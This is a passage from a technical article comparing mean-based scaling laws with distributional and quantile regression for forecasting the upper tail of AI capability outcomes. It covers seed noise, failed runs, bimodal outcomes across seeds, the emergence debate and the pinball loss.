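# Forecasting the Full Distribution of AI Capabilities: Distributional Regression Compared with Mean-Based Scaling Laws

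## What a scaling law estimates and what a tail forecast needs

A scaling law is an equation that relates an AI model's performance to the resources used to train it. Researchers train a series of small models, fit a curve to the results and extend it to larger models not yet built. The curve gives one central value at each scale, but risk assessment often depends on the chance that a new model will do much better than that value. Distributional regression methods estimate how the whole range of outcomes changes with scale, including its unlikely upper end.

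In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a large body of text. Pre-training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOPs, that this takes. For a standard model with N parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D tokens of text, compute is roughly 6ND. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) introduced Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters that was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOPs. Compute varies across models by many powers of ten, so forecasters usually work with log-compute, the base-10 logarithm of the FLOP count. Chinchilla's log-compute is 23.8, and a model with ten times the compute would have a log-compute of 24.8.

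Researchers measure a model's performance by its loss and its benchmark scores. Loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better prediction. A benchmark score is usually the share of test questions the model answers correctly. Post-training, such as instruction tuning or reinforcement learning, comes between the two measurements and turns the pre-trained base model into a usable product. Scaling laws work best for loss, but concern about dangerous capabilities is mostly about benchmark scores. Drawing on earlier studies, *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes benchmark results as noisy and only weakly coupled to pre-training loss.

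### The standard curve

Most work on the subject uses some kind of power law. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed 51 papers and found that 45 of them put a power law to their data. The best-known version comes from Hoffmann and colleagues:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss an ideal predictor would still have, because text is never fully predictable. The parameter term, A/N^α, is the extra loss from the model's limited size. The data term, B/D^β, is the extra loss from training for a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text. As Zhao and Ren (2026) explain in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, a tenfold increase in a resource multiplies the corresponding extra loss by 10^−α, where α is that resource's exponent.

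Hoffmann and colleagues reported E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, but these values were slightly wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues reconstructed 240 of the runs from a published figure, refitted the same equation and got E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. They traced the errors to rounding and to an optimiser that had stopped too early, which the original team confirmed. The refitted equation predicts a loss of 1.974 for Chinchilla itself, while the original equation with unrounded values predicts 1.921. The main practical advice, to increase parameters and data at about the same rate, still held after the correction, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) later confirmed it.

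The equation also assumes that parameters and data do not interact. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) relaxes this assumption by raising the sum of the parameter and data terms to a fitted power. On held-out runs within the range of the paper's data, the average error fell from 0.77% to 0.41% in one collection of models and from 0.81% to 0.33% in another.

### Why the usual fit lies near a median

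To choose the five constants, Hoffmann and colleagues minimised a penalty on the residual r, the difference between the natural logarithms of predicted and observed loss. A residual of 0.001 is therefore a miss of about 0.1%. The penalty is the Huber loss:

H(r) = r²/2 if |r| ≤ δ, and H(r) = δ(|r| − δ/2) if |r| > δ

They set δ to 0.001. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, call this the most common choice in the field.

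The slope of the penalty determines what kind of centre the curve estimates. Inside δ the slope equals the residual, so a run twice as far from the curve pulls on it twice as hard. Least squares works the same way and yields the conditional mean, the average outcome among cases with the same inputs. Outside δ the slope is constant, so a run that misses by 5% pulls no harder than one that misses by 0.5%, and the curve settles at a conditional median, with roughly as many runs above it as below. *Exact Coordinate Descent for High-Dimensional Regularized Huber Regression* (2025) calls the one-variable case a "Huberized median", and *DL101 Neural Network Outputs and Loss Functions* (2025) gives the limiting case, in which a pure absolute-error penalty leads to median regression.

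With δ at 0.001, most runs seem to fall outside it:

- The likelihood that Besiroglu and colleagues report for their refit implies an average absolute residual of about 0.005, or five times δ. Some of this is measurement error, since they read the losses off a colour scale accurate only to about 0.01.
- The held-out errors of 0.77% and 0.81% that Videau and colleagues found for the standard equation are about eight times δ.
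- In *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026), the average penalty for a fit of the same equation corresponds to a residual of about 0.0085 on the training runs. On held-out runs, across a gap of up to 1,024 times in compute, it corresponds to about 0.09.

Hoffmann and colleagues found that lowering δ below 0.001 did not change their predictions, as one would expect if the penalty already acted like absolute error. Similarly, *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) reports that cutting δ a hundredfold, to 0.00001, made little difference to its main conclusions. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) uses a much larger δ of 0.1, which puts typical residuals in the quadratic zone and brings the fit closer to a mean.

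The median of log loss is the logarithm of the median loss, so a median fit to log loss converts directly back to the median loss. A mean fit converts back to the geometric mean, which is lower than the ordinary average whenever outcomes vary. Here, "mean-based" describes any scaling law that gives a single central curve, whether a mean or a median. The distinction seems to matter little for loss. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* also includes a squared-error fit, whose average penalty on held-out runs was 10.6, against 9.0 for the Huber fit (in units of 10^−5). Both fits had a penalty below 1 on the training runs.

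### Ten models with the same compute

Suppose ten developers each train a model with the same compute, and an evaluator scores all ten on the same test. The table shows two invented sets of results.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores (%) | 41, 43, 44, 45, 46, 47, 48, 50, 58, 78 | 42, 44, 45, 46, 46, 47, 48, 58, 62, 62 |
| Mean | 50 | 50 |
| Median | 46.5 | 46.5 |
| 0.9 quantile | 58 | 62 |
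| Share above 55 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Share above 70 | 0.1 | 0 |

The conditional distribution is the full set of possible scores at this level of compute, with their probabilities. The ten scores are a small sample from it. A quantile is the value below which a stated share of outcomes falls. With so few models, estimating one requires a convention, and the table uses the lowest score that no more than one of the ten models exceeds. The exceedance probability is the chance of an outcome above a stated threshold, and the last two rows show estimates for thresholds of 55 and 70. Quantiles and exceedance probabilities carry the same information, so for a smoothly varying score, the chance of exceeding the 0.98 quantile is 2%.

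Suppose a score above 70 indicates a dangerous capability. One model in ten scores above 70 in group A and none does in group B, even though the two groups have the same mean and median. More precise estimates of the mean and median would therefore not distinguish them. At a threshold of 55, a larger share of group B scores above the threshold, so neither group is riskier in every case. A forecaster has to know the shape of the distribution near the threshold that matters.

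The European Union's code of practice for advanced AI models already requires developers to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk and compare the estimates with measurable tiers set in advance, according to a summary by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. A benchmark score is at most one input to such an estimate, but the probability of a high score is more useful than the typical score.

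The basic check on a forecast quantile is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall at or below the predicted value, or inside a predicted interval. If a forecaster had put the 0.9 quantile at 55, coverage would be 0.8 in group A and 0.7 in group B, which would suggest that the forecast was too low for both. Ten models allow only a rough check, and almost no check of a 0.98 quantile. Even with fifty models, only one would fall above that quantile on average. Li and colleagues found that, among papers that reported the number of data points used to fit a scaling law, most had fewer than fifty.

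### A distribution over what?

The scores in the example differ because ten developers made different choices. Scores can also vary for other reasons, so a stated probability is clear only if the forecaster says which sources of variation it covers.

| What varies | What stays fixed | Typical question |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | Recipe and compute | How much would the loss change if the developer repeated the run? |
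| Recipe | Compute | How high might another developer's model score on the same budget? |
| Problems in a test | Model | Is the model moderately good at every problem, or perfect at half of them? |
| Attempts at one problem | Model and problem | What is the chance of at least one success in 100 tries? |
| Plausible curves | The data behind the fit | Where might the central value lie at a larger scale? |

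If a developer repeats a run and changes only the seed, the results still vary. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues, 2026) attributes noise in measured loss to the order of the data, the random starting values and the finite size of the validation set. Its main grid of runs uses a single seed and data stream, so measuring this noise requires separate repeat runs.

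Zhang and colleagues study variation across recipes, which differ in data, architecture and post-training. They use thousands of released models to estimate what they call a capability boundary, a high quantile of benchmark score at each level of pre-training compute. Their method, quantile regression, fits the chosen quantile directly by minimising an asymmetric penalty known as the pinball loss. The result describes the models that people happened to build and evaluate. They point out that the true boundary could lie above their estimate if a rare type of recipe consistently scores higher.

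A single score can also hide how much one model's results vary between attempts. A model that scores 50% on a test of 100 problems may solve the same 50 every time and never solve the rest, so further attempts gain nothing. Or it may have an even chance of solving each problem, and then two independent attempts at each would solve 75 problems on average. Repeated attempts matter most when success is rare. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each try has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 independent tries, which is important if a malicious user can keep trying and recognise a success.

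Uncertainty about the curve comes from the limits of what researchers know, rather than from variation between models. Mlodozeniec and Frei found curves that fitted existing runs at least as well as the standard fit but differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach a target loss. More runs over a wider range of compute can reduce this uncertainty and give better measurements of the differences between recipes, but they cannot remove those differences.

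A forecast for the next large model generally has to combine several of these sources. If the model's developer is not yet known, the variance of its score is the variance of recipes around a plausible curve, averaged over all the plausible curves, plus the variance between the curves. A band that reflects only differences between seeds would be far too narrow for this forecast, even if it were accurate for a repeated run.

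### The error band as a forecast

A central curve with an error band is a distributional forecast. Besiroglu and colleagues make the connection explicit by converting the Huber penalty into a probability distribution for the residuals. The distribution is symmetric, and its one scale constant applies to every run. Their reported likelihood implies that 2% of runs will have a loss at least 1.5% below the curve, and this share is the same at every level of compute because the scale is fixed.

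The assumed shape of the distribution has a large effect on probabilities far from the centre. The distribution in their conversion is almost exactly a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal curve. If both have the same centre and the same average absolute residual, an outcome with a one in 1,000 chance under the normal curve has a chance of about one in 100 under the Laplace. The same problem arises in Group A, where the scores are skewed. A normal curve with that group's mean and standard deviation gives a chance of about 3% for a score above 70, but one of the ten models scored above 70.

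Bands also differ in what they cover. Ajroldi and colleagues calculate 95% prediction intervals for the best batch size and learning rate of a larger model, under the assumptions of their fitted equation. Zhao and Ren draw a 90% band for the mean, which widens as the forecast moves beyond the data. It shows where the curve may lie, not where a single new model may fall, and it takes the power law and the loss floor as given. Even an interval for the curve's parameters can be much too narrow. Hoffmann and colleagues reported an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that links the best model size to compute, but Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that this precision would have required about 600,000 training runs.

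Distributional regression drops some of these restrictions. It allows the spread to change with compute and the upper tail to differ from the lower one. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed larger residuals in their runs at or below 10^21 FLOPs than in the rest, which is some reason to doubt a constant spread even for loss. The central question is whether this flexibility improves tail forecasts in practice, or whether the larger errors come from choosing the wrong curve and from change over time. In *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, residuals were ten times as large on held-out runs as on training runs. This suggests that the curve is the main problem for loss, since a better description of the scatter among the small runs would not have corrected the increase. The answer may differ for benchmark scores, because scores vary much more among models with similar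 compute than loss does among repeated runs.

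## Where constant variance and symmetry fail in AI data

A central curve with a single symmetric error band depends on two assumptions about how outcomes scatter. Write each outcome as

y = f(x) + ε

where x is log-compute, y is a log loss or a benchmark score, f(x) is the central curve and ε is the residual. The assumptions are:

- Constant variance: Var(ε | x) = σ², with the same σ at every x.
- Symmetry: P(ε > t | x) = P(ε < −t | x) for every t. An outcome is as likely to land a given distance above the curve as the same distance below it.

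If the residuals are also normal, the 0.02 and 0.98 quantiles lie 2.05σ below and above the curve at every scale. A forecaster can then estimate σ from small runs and apply it to a large one. But if the spread changes with scale, the band between these quantiles will have the wrong width for the large run. If the scatter is lopsided, the band can be too wide on one side and too narrow on the other.

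Whether the variance is constant also depends on whether the variable is loss or log loss. Constant variance in log loss means that the standard deviation of the loss is a fixed percentage of the loss, so it shrinks as the loss falls with scale.

### Loss across repeated runs

The simplest test of constant variance is to repeat the same recipe at several scales. Ajroldi and colleagues did part of this in their OpenEuroLLM study. They estimated the noise due to the finite validation set from the variation in loss among its 204,800 sequences, and found that this noise shrinks as model size and token budget grow. To measure seed noise, they trained a 50-million-parameter model on 6 billion tokens with five seeds.

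At the best learning rate and batch size, the five losses had a standard deviation of 0.0027. Finite sampling contributed 0.00063 and the seed 0.00267. Because variances add, the seed accounts for about 95% of the total variance. The study shows that sampling noise shrinks with scale, but it doesn't show how seed noise changes, because the seed experiment covered only one model size and one token budget. At that size and budget, seed noise was up to three times as large with a higher learning rate or a smaller batch.

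Other researchers have repeated runs at larger sizes. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) and *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) include repeated runs of models trained on small datasets. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) compared methods for training with 4-bit numbers and trained each of two large models three times on a trillion tokens.

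| Source | Model | Training text | Repeats | Variation in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ajroldi and colleagues | 50 million parameters | 6 billion tokens | 5 | Standard deviation 0.0027 |
| *Pre-training under infinite compute* | 300 million | 200 million tokens | 5 | Standard deviation 0.0082 |
| *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* | 1.5 billion | 1 billion distinct tokens | 3 | Standard deviation 0.0002 to 0.0032 |
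| Agrusa and colleagues | 8 billion | 1 trillion tokens | 3 | Largest gap 0.027% (training), 0.064% (validation) |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 30 billion, about 3 billion active | 1 trillion tokens | 3 | Largest gap 0.06% (training), 0.04% (validation) |

The last two rows give the gap between the highest and lowest of three runs. For three draws from a normal distribution, this gap averages 1.7 standard deviations. Dividing by 1.7 gives estimated standard deviations of about 0.02% to 0.04% of the loss. By comparison, 0.0027 is about 0.1% of a loss near 3. Noise seems to be smaller in the large models, but the training recipes differ and there are few repeat runs. With three runs, a 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation extends from about half the estimate to six times it.

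Training settings can matter as much as scale. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, the standard deviation was fifteen times as large at a batch size of 256 as at 32, but the learning rate was also four times as high at the largest batch as at the smallest. That difference may explain why Ajroldi and colleagues found the opposite, more noise with smaller batches. Both results fit the idea that high learning rates add noise. The exact source of randomness seems to matter less. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, changing only the starting values gave a standard deviation of 0.0076 and changing only the data order gave 0.0072, so either source alone produced most of the 0.0082 that came from changing both. If the two effects were independent, changing both would have given 0.0105.

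The most direct evidence of a trend comes from *Predictable Scale* (2025), which introduces a scaling law called Farseer. Farseer lets the effect of extra data vary with model size, so less of the residual comes from a poorly fitting curve. The residuals looked like normal noise, and their amplitude fell from 0.002 to 0.0004 as models grew. Loss falls by much less than a factor of five over that range, so the noise must also have shrunk as a percentage of loss. This matches the larger residuals that Hoffmann and colleagues saw in their smaller runs. A single σ estimated from all sizes would make the band too wide for the largest models.

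This failure of constant variance probably has little effect on forecasts of loss, because run-to-run noise is small compared with errors in the curve. When Ajroldi and colleagues used the standard equation to predict the loss of a held-out 1.7-billion-parameter model, the typical error was 0.0174, more than six times the seed noise they had measured in their small model. The more flexible equation from Videau and colleagues reduced the error to 0.0056.

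### When constant noise is a reasonable assumption

Some researchers have fair grounds for assuming constant noise. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Feature-invariant Scaling Laws for Efficient A/B Experimentation in Recommendation Systems*, fit power laws to recommendation models at Meta. They assume that the noise on log loss is independent and normal with constant variance, and report that training noise is "relatively stationary" across model sizes when researchers scale the models with correct normalisation and regularisation. To decide whether a proposed change to a model will help at full scale, they fit up to five small runs, the largest of which uses about a quarter of the full run's compute.

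A gradual trend in the noise would make little difference over a fourfold range of compute with stable and similarly tuned runs. Five runs would be too few to detect one anyway, because fitting three coefficients leaves only two degrees of freedom for estimating σ. The interval that Chen and colleagues calculate, like Zhao and Ren's band, covers the curve and not the scatter of single runs, which is enough for comparing two designs.

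*Data Scaling Laws in NMT* (2022), a study of machine translation, assumes a standard deviation equal to 2% of the loss to simulate how training noise affects the fitted exponent. The resulting exponents had a standard deviation of 0.02. The 2% figure was the upper end of the variation observed, and the paper predicts less variation with larger datasets, so a constant is a cautious simplification for this purpose. Extending the same constant over many powers of ten in compute would be much harder to justify.

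### Failed runs

The distribution of loss across runs is close to symmetric when every run trains normally. But training is sometimes unstable, and runs that go wrong usually end with a higher loss, which gives the distribution a longer upper tail.

In *Straight to Zero* (2025), five runs of each configuration of a 111-million-parameter model gave very similar losses, except at the highest constant learning rate. At that rate, the loss sometimes spiked during training, and some runs never fully recovered. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) studied Pythia language models at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size. Training was mostly stable, but two of the ten runs at the largest size had loss spikes and unusual benchmark scores.

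Failures can also occur under an ordinary recipe. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports results for eight seeds of one language model. Five reached a perplexity (the exponential of the loss) between 19.0 and 19.7, while the other three ended at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5. A symmetric band for the loss that included the worst run would also extend down to a perplexity of about 9.5, half the best result.

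Larger models can be more prone to such failures. Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, inserted random tokens into clean text and trained models of about 480 million to 5.2 billion parameters, with 20 seeds per setting. They counted a run as diverged if its loss stayed at least 0.5 above its previous minimum for 600 steps. No run on clean text diverged. With random tokens, divergence became more common as models grew, especially in depth. A model with 35 layers and 2.5 billion parameters diverged in 15% of runs when only 5% of the tokens were random. The inserted noise was artificial, but the result shows that the chance of failure can rise with scale even if ordinary variation between runs falls.

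For forecasts of dangerous capabilities, this low-capability tail matters less than the high-capability one. A failed run produces a weaker model, and a developer who notices the problem can restart it. But including failed runs when estimating a single σ also widens the band on the high-capability side.

### Benchmark scores

Benchmark scores vary much more between repeated runs than loss does. Agrusa and colleagues also tested the models from their repeated runs on benchmarks, and measured the gap between the best and worst of three runs as a percentage of the best score. The gaps ranged from 0.7% to 9.8%, compared with at most 0.064% for loss. The widest was on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning, where the 8-billion-parameter model scored about 30%, so the gap was about three points.

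Other measurements are of a similar size:

- Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, reports swings of 2–4% in accuracy from random variation, for models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens.
- In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three seeds of a 3-billion-parameter model differed by 0.5 points on an average of many tasks, and by 1.6 points on a single grammar benchmark.

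Averages are steadier because differences between individual answers partly cancel. Van der Wal and colleagues found similar accuracy across most seeds, but only moderate agreement on individual questions (about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). All these figures come from repeated runs of one training recipe, so they don't include the wider spread among released models.

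Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, tested whether noisy benchmarks are also harder to forecast. They trained 20 models with 1 billion parameters, ten to study the effect of starting values and ten to study data order. Benchmarks with more variation between runs also fluctuated more between successive checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, scores varied by 1.7 points over the last 30 checkpoints of a single run. Using this measure of noise, which needs only one training run, they compared 30 benchmarks and found a correlation of 0.65 between a benchmark's noise and the error of a scaling-law forecast for a 13-billion-parameter model. Noise therefore statistically accounts for about 43% of the variation in error between benchmarks. A poorly chosen curve is a likely cause of some of the rest.

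Scores also cannot fall below 0 or rise above 1. If they scatter symmetrically around a central value m, none can be further from m than the nearer limit is, so the standard deviation cannot exceed the smaller of m and 1 − m. If the standard deviation stays at 0.05, the scores cannot be symmetric once the central score passes 0.95. A normal curve centred at 0.95 with that standard deviation gives a 16% chance of a score above 1.

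Without symmetry, the limit on the standard deviation is looser, at √(m(1 − m)), but the spread usually shrinks well before reaching it. If a model has probability m of answering each of n independent questions correctly, the standard deviation of its score is √(m(1 − m)/n). On a test of 100 questions, this is 5 points when m is 0.5, 2.2 points when m is 0.95 and 1 point when m is 0.99. Differences between runs also shrink near the ends of the score range if noise has the same effect as a small change in compute, because the curve is flat there.

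A common remedy is to fit the curve to log(m/(1 − m)) instead of m. Constant noise on this scale never produces scores below 0 or above 1, and its effect on m shrinks near both limits, roughly in proportion to m(1 − m). This works well if the scores form a single group around the curve.

### Runs that form two groups

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that the scores of repeated runs can form two separate groups. They trained small transformers, the standard architecture for language models, to count and to add, using 250 seeds at each model size for counting and 200 for addition. They varied the number of layers and the width of each layer separately. The test problems were longer than any in training, so a model could succeed only by learning a method that extends to longer problems. Counting models trained on lengths up to 30 and were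 tested at length 60, while addition models trained on lengths up to 35 and were tested at length 40.

On addition, every run failed at the smallest sizes. Once models had at least three layers, or two attention heads per layer, some runs scored high while others still scored low. As models grew further, more of the runs succeeded. Different summaries of the same runs changed in different ways:

- The mode, or most common score, jumped suddenly from low to high.
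- The mean rose more gradually.
- The share of runs with accuracy above 20%, which the researchers counted as successes, also rose gradually, apart from a jump between two and three layers.
- The mean score of the successful runs followed the same pattern as their share.

A researcher who trains one model at each size will usually get a result near the mode, and may therefore see a sudden jump. The shape of the curve depends partly on luck. When Zhao and colleagues followed individual seeds across model sizes, some gave an abrupt curve and others a nearly straight line.

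The average was even more misleading for counting. As the researchers made the models wider, the mean score first fell and then rose. The mean among successful runs rose throughout, so the initial fall came entirely from a lower chance of success.

On a grammar task, the spread of scores across runs increased with model size. The models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted two different rules, and the test showed which rule each model had adopted. The scores of 80 runs with three layers formed one group around 70%, while most runs with six layers scored 100% and some scored 0%. The larger models applied a rule more consistently, but some applied the wrong one.

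### A forecast for two clusters

Suppose 30% of runs score 90% on a test and the other 70% score 5%. The mean is 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 5 = 30.5%, a score that no run comes near. The standard deviation is 85 × √(0.3 × 0.7), or about 39 points. A normal curve with this mean and standard deviation gives about a 10% chance of a score above 80%, but the true chance is 30%. It also gives a 22% chance of a score below zero.

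The table repeats the calculation as the share of successful runs rises, with the two scores held at 90% and 5%.

| Runs that succeed | Mean score | Median score | Standard deviation (points) | Chance above 80%, normal curve | Chance above 80%, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.3% | 5% | 18.5 | Under 0.01% | 5% |
| 30% | 30.5% | 5% | 39 | 10% | 30% |
| 60% | 56% | 90% | 42 | 28% | 60% |
| 95% | 85.8% | 90% | 18.5 | 62% | 95% |

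Constant variance and symmetry both fail here. The standard deviation more than doubles and then returns to its original value. The long tail is above the mean when success is rare and below it when success is common. The normal curve's relative error is largest in the first row, where the capability has only just become possible. There, the curve gives a high score a chance of less than one in 10,000, but the true chance is one in 20. The error also depends on the threshold. When 30% of runs succeed, the normal curve is almost exactly right in giving a 31% chance of a score above 50%.

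As the chance of success rises smoothly, the median score jumps from 5% to 90% when half the runs succeed. The 0.98 quantile jumps much earlier, when just over 2% succeed. Forecasting a high quantile could therefore give an earlier warning, but only with enough data. If 5% of runs succeed, there is a 60% chance that ten runs will include no successes. A mixture model, which gives each cluster its own centre and probability, can describe the two groups, but it also needs examples from both.

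### The debate over emergence

Researchers call an ability emergent if it is absent in smaller models and appears abruptly in larger ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of AI models, summarises a long dispute about these abilities. Wei and colleagues reported many examples in 2022. A year later, Schaeffer and colleagues argued that these were artefacts of all-or-nothing metrics, which can make gradual improvement look abrupt. Suppose a correct answer requires 30 correct tokens in a row, and the model gets each one right independently. If its accuracy on single tokens improves from 90% to 99%, its chance of a fully correct answer rises from 4% to 74%.

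The review concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not all, because researchers have also observed sharp transitions in continuous measures. Zhao and colleagues provide one such test. For addition, they replaced exact-match accuracy with a continuous error score, which takes the highest loss on any token in each answer and averages it over all the answers:

error = (1/n) Σⱼ maxᵢ Lᵢⱼ

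Here n is the number of test problems and Lᵢⱼ is the loss on token i of answer j. The runs still formed two groups on this measure.

They then tested larger models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Full training runs would have cost too much, so they started from existing Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. They reset the final attention layer and the output layer to random values, and continued training the whole model on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. For the smaller model they did this 80 times for each mixture:

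- With 5% MMLU questions in the mixture, most runs scored near zero because they failed to answer in the required format.
- With 10%, one group stayed near zero and another scored 25% or more, which is what random guessing achieves.
- With more than 20%, all 80 runs scored around the guessing level or above it.

The larger model scored at or above that level in every run with the 10% mixture. In another series with 20 runs per mixture, its scores fell into two groups at lower proportions of MMLU questions.

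For the smaller model with the 10% mixture, Zhao and colleagues applied Hartigan's dip test to the loss on MMLU answers. The test measures how far the observed distribution is from the closest distribution with a single peak. The result was p < 0.001, meaning that data from a single-peaked distribution would produce a difference this large less than once in 1,000 times. The loss on MMLU answers also showed groups among the low-scoring runs that were not visible in their accuracy. But the ordinary language-modelling loss of the 80 runs had a single, nearly symmetric peak, so a forecaster who checked the assumptions on that loss would have found nothing wrong.

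These results support part of each side's case. Individual models differed sharply in what they had learned, even when measured with a continuous metric. But the size at which one model succeeds is not a fixed threshold, since other runs succeed at smaller sizes and the chance of success often changes gradually. The MMLU result is weaker evidence about knowledge than it may appear, because much of the gap between the two groups is the difference between failing to give a valid answer and guessing. A user might close that gap with better prompting or a little extra training.

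### Evidence from full training runs

The main experiments used small models and narrow tasks. Each of the 80 MMLU runs began with almost all the weights of the same pre-trained model, so the results show how much outcomes vary after a partial reset. Fully independent training runs could vary more or less.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, addressed this limit with the Pythia models, which have ten fully trained seeds at each of five sizes. They gave each model a prompt, such as a sequence of numbers to repeat, and checked whether its most likely next token was correct. All ten seeds learned the repetition task at 160 million and 410 million parameters, but some of the smaller models never did. Larger models learned it earlier in training on average, though the timing varied between seeds.

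The probability of the correct token also rose abruptly during training. This measure is continuous, so its jump did not come from a right-or-wrong criterion, which would divide the runs into two groups in any case. The researchers traced the rise to attention patterns, which determine which earlier tokens a model uses. When they copied the patterns of 16 attention heads from the checkpoint just after the jump into the one just before it, they recovered most of the improvement.

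These tests cover only simple tasks and models with at most 410 million parameters. Ten successes in ten runs are compatible with a failure rate as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. *Below the Noise Floor* (2026) reports two groups of outcomes in a larger, 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to imitate another model, but it used only three to six seeds per condition and about 700 training examples from one narrow domain.

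For much larger models, there is little evidence on whether scores from repeated runs split into separate groups. Agrusa and colleagues found no obvious split on the benchmarks they reported, but they trained each model only three times. If 10% of runs belonged to a separate high-scoring group, there would be a 73% chance that none of the three runs came from it.

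## Quantile regression and the choice of a high quantile

When the spread or shape of outcomes changes with compute, a forecaster can estimate the upper tail directly instead of deriving it from the centre. Quantile regression does this by fitting a curve with a lopsided penalty that depends on the chosen quantile level τ.

### The pinball loss

For an outcome y and a predicted quantile q, the pinball loss is

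ρ(y, q) = τ(y − q) if y ≥ q, and ρ(y, q) = (1 − τ)(q − y) if y < q

With τ at 0.98, a prediction one point too low has a loss of 0.98, which is 49 times the loss of 0.02 for a prediction one point too high.

Koenker (2017), in *Quantile regression 40 years on*, gives a short proof that this penalty leads to the right quantile. Let F(q) be the probability of an outcome at or below q. The expected loss is

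R(q) = τ ∫_q^∞ (y − q) dF(y) + (1 − τ) ∫_−∞^q (q − y) dF(y)

A small increase in q saves τ per point on every outcome above q and costs 1 − τ per point on every outcome below it. The slope of the expected loss is therefore

R′(q) = −τ(1 − F(q)) + (1 − τ)F(q) = F(q) − τ

The slope is negative when F(q) < τ and positive when F(q) > τ, so the minimum is where F(q) = τ. If a range of values satisfies this equation, the convention is to take the smallest.

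Suppose five models with the same compute score 40, 45, 50, 55 and 80. If the prediction is 50, the two lower scores are below it by a total of 15 points and the two higher scores are above it by a total of 35. At τ = 0.5, the total loss is 0.5 × 15 + 0.5 × 35 = 25. At τ = 0.98, it is 0.02 × 15 + 0.98 × 35 = 34.6, and the two higher scores account for 34.3 of that. The table gives the total loss for other predictions.

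| Prediction | Total loss, τ = 0.5 | Total loss, τ = 0.98 | Part of the 0.98 loss due to underprediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 27.5 | 49.1 | 49.0 |
| 50 | 25.0 | 34.6 | 34.3 |
| 55 | 27.5 | 25.1 | 24.5 |
| 80 | 65.0 | 2.6 | 0 |
| 85 | 77.5 | 3.1 | 0 |

The best prediction is the median, 50, at τ = 0.5 and the highest score, 80, at τ = 0.98. With fewer than 50 models at a single level of compute, the 0.98 fit always equals the highest score.

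Koenker and Bassett (1978), in *Regression Quantiles*, extended this idea from a single number to a regression by replacing q with a linear function of the inputs and choosing the coefficients that minimise the total loss. Median regression, a special case, is much older. Koenker writes that Boscovich and Laplace worked on versions of it in the 18th century, but that nobody seems to have seen the value of regressions for other quantiles until the 1970s. At τ = 0.5 the pinball loss is half the absolute error, so the usual Huber fits to log loss are already close to median regressions. The method also works with nonlinear curves, such as the sigmoid that Zhang and colleagues fit with a smoothed pinball loss.

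Koenker also shows that, with n outcomes and p coefficients, between τn − p and τn outcomes are strictly below the fitted line, provided that no more than p lie exactly on it. A straight line fitted to 1,000 models at the 0.98 level would have 978 to 980 of them below it. A model already above the line could score any amount higher without changing the fit.

### What the method still assumes

A central curve with a constant error band forces the 0.98 quantile to run parallel to the centre. Quantile regression gives each quantile its own coefficients, so it can show, for example, the median rising by 8 points with each tenfold increase in compute while the 0.98 quantile rises by 12. It also does not require symmetry or a named distribution. If 30% of runs score 90% and the rest score 5%, the 0.98 quantile is 90%, but a normal curve with the same mean and standard deviation puts it at an impossible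 110%.

*Distributional Regression for Data Analysis* (Klein, 2024) explains that the standard theory lets outcomes scatter in different ways but assumes they are independent once the inputs are known. That independence is doubtful for released language models. In early 2025, the leaderboard data that Zhang and colleagues used included 197 models built on Llama-3-8B. These models share the strengths and weaknesses of one base model, so they probably provide much less information than 197 separately trained models would.

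The forecaster also has to choose the form of the curve. *Quantile regression under misspecification* points out that most work on the method assumes a correct linear form. If the form is wrong, the fit is still the line with the lowest pinball loss, but it may not be the intended quantile at a given level of compute. Overall coverage in the fitting data won't reveal the problem, because Koenker's result keeps it near τ whatever the true shape. A 0.98 line could lie above every small model but only 90% of the large ones. Coverage is informative on new data, or within separate ranges of compute, which is how Zhang and colleagues check it.

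Finally, high quantiles need a lot of data. At one level of compute, the standard error of an estimated quantile is approximately

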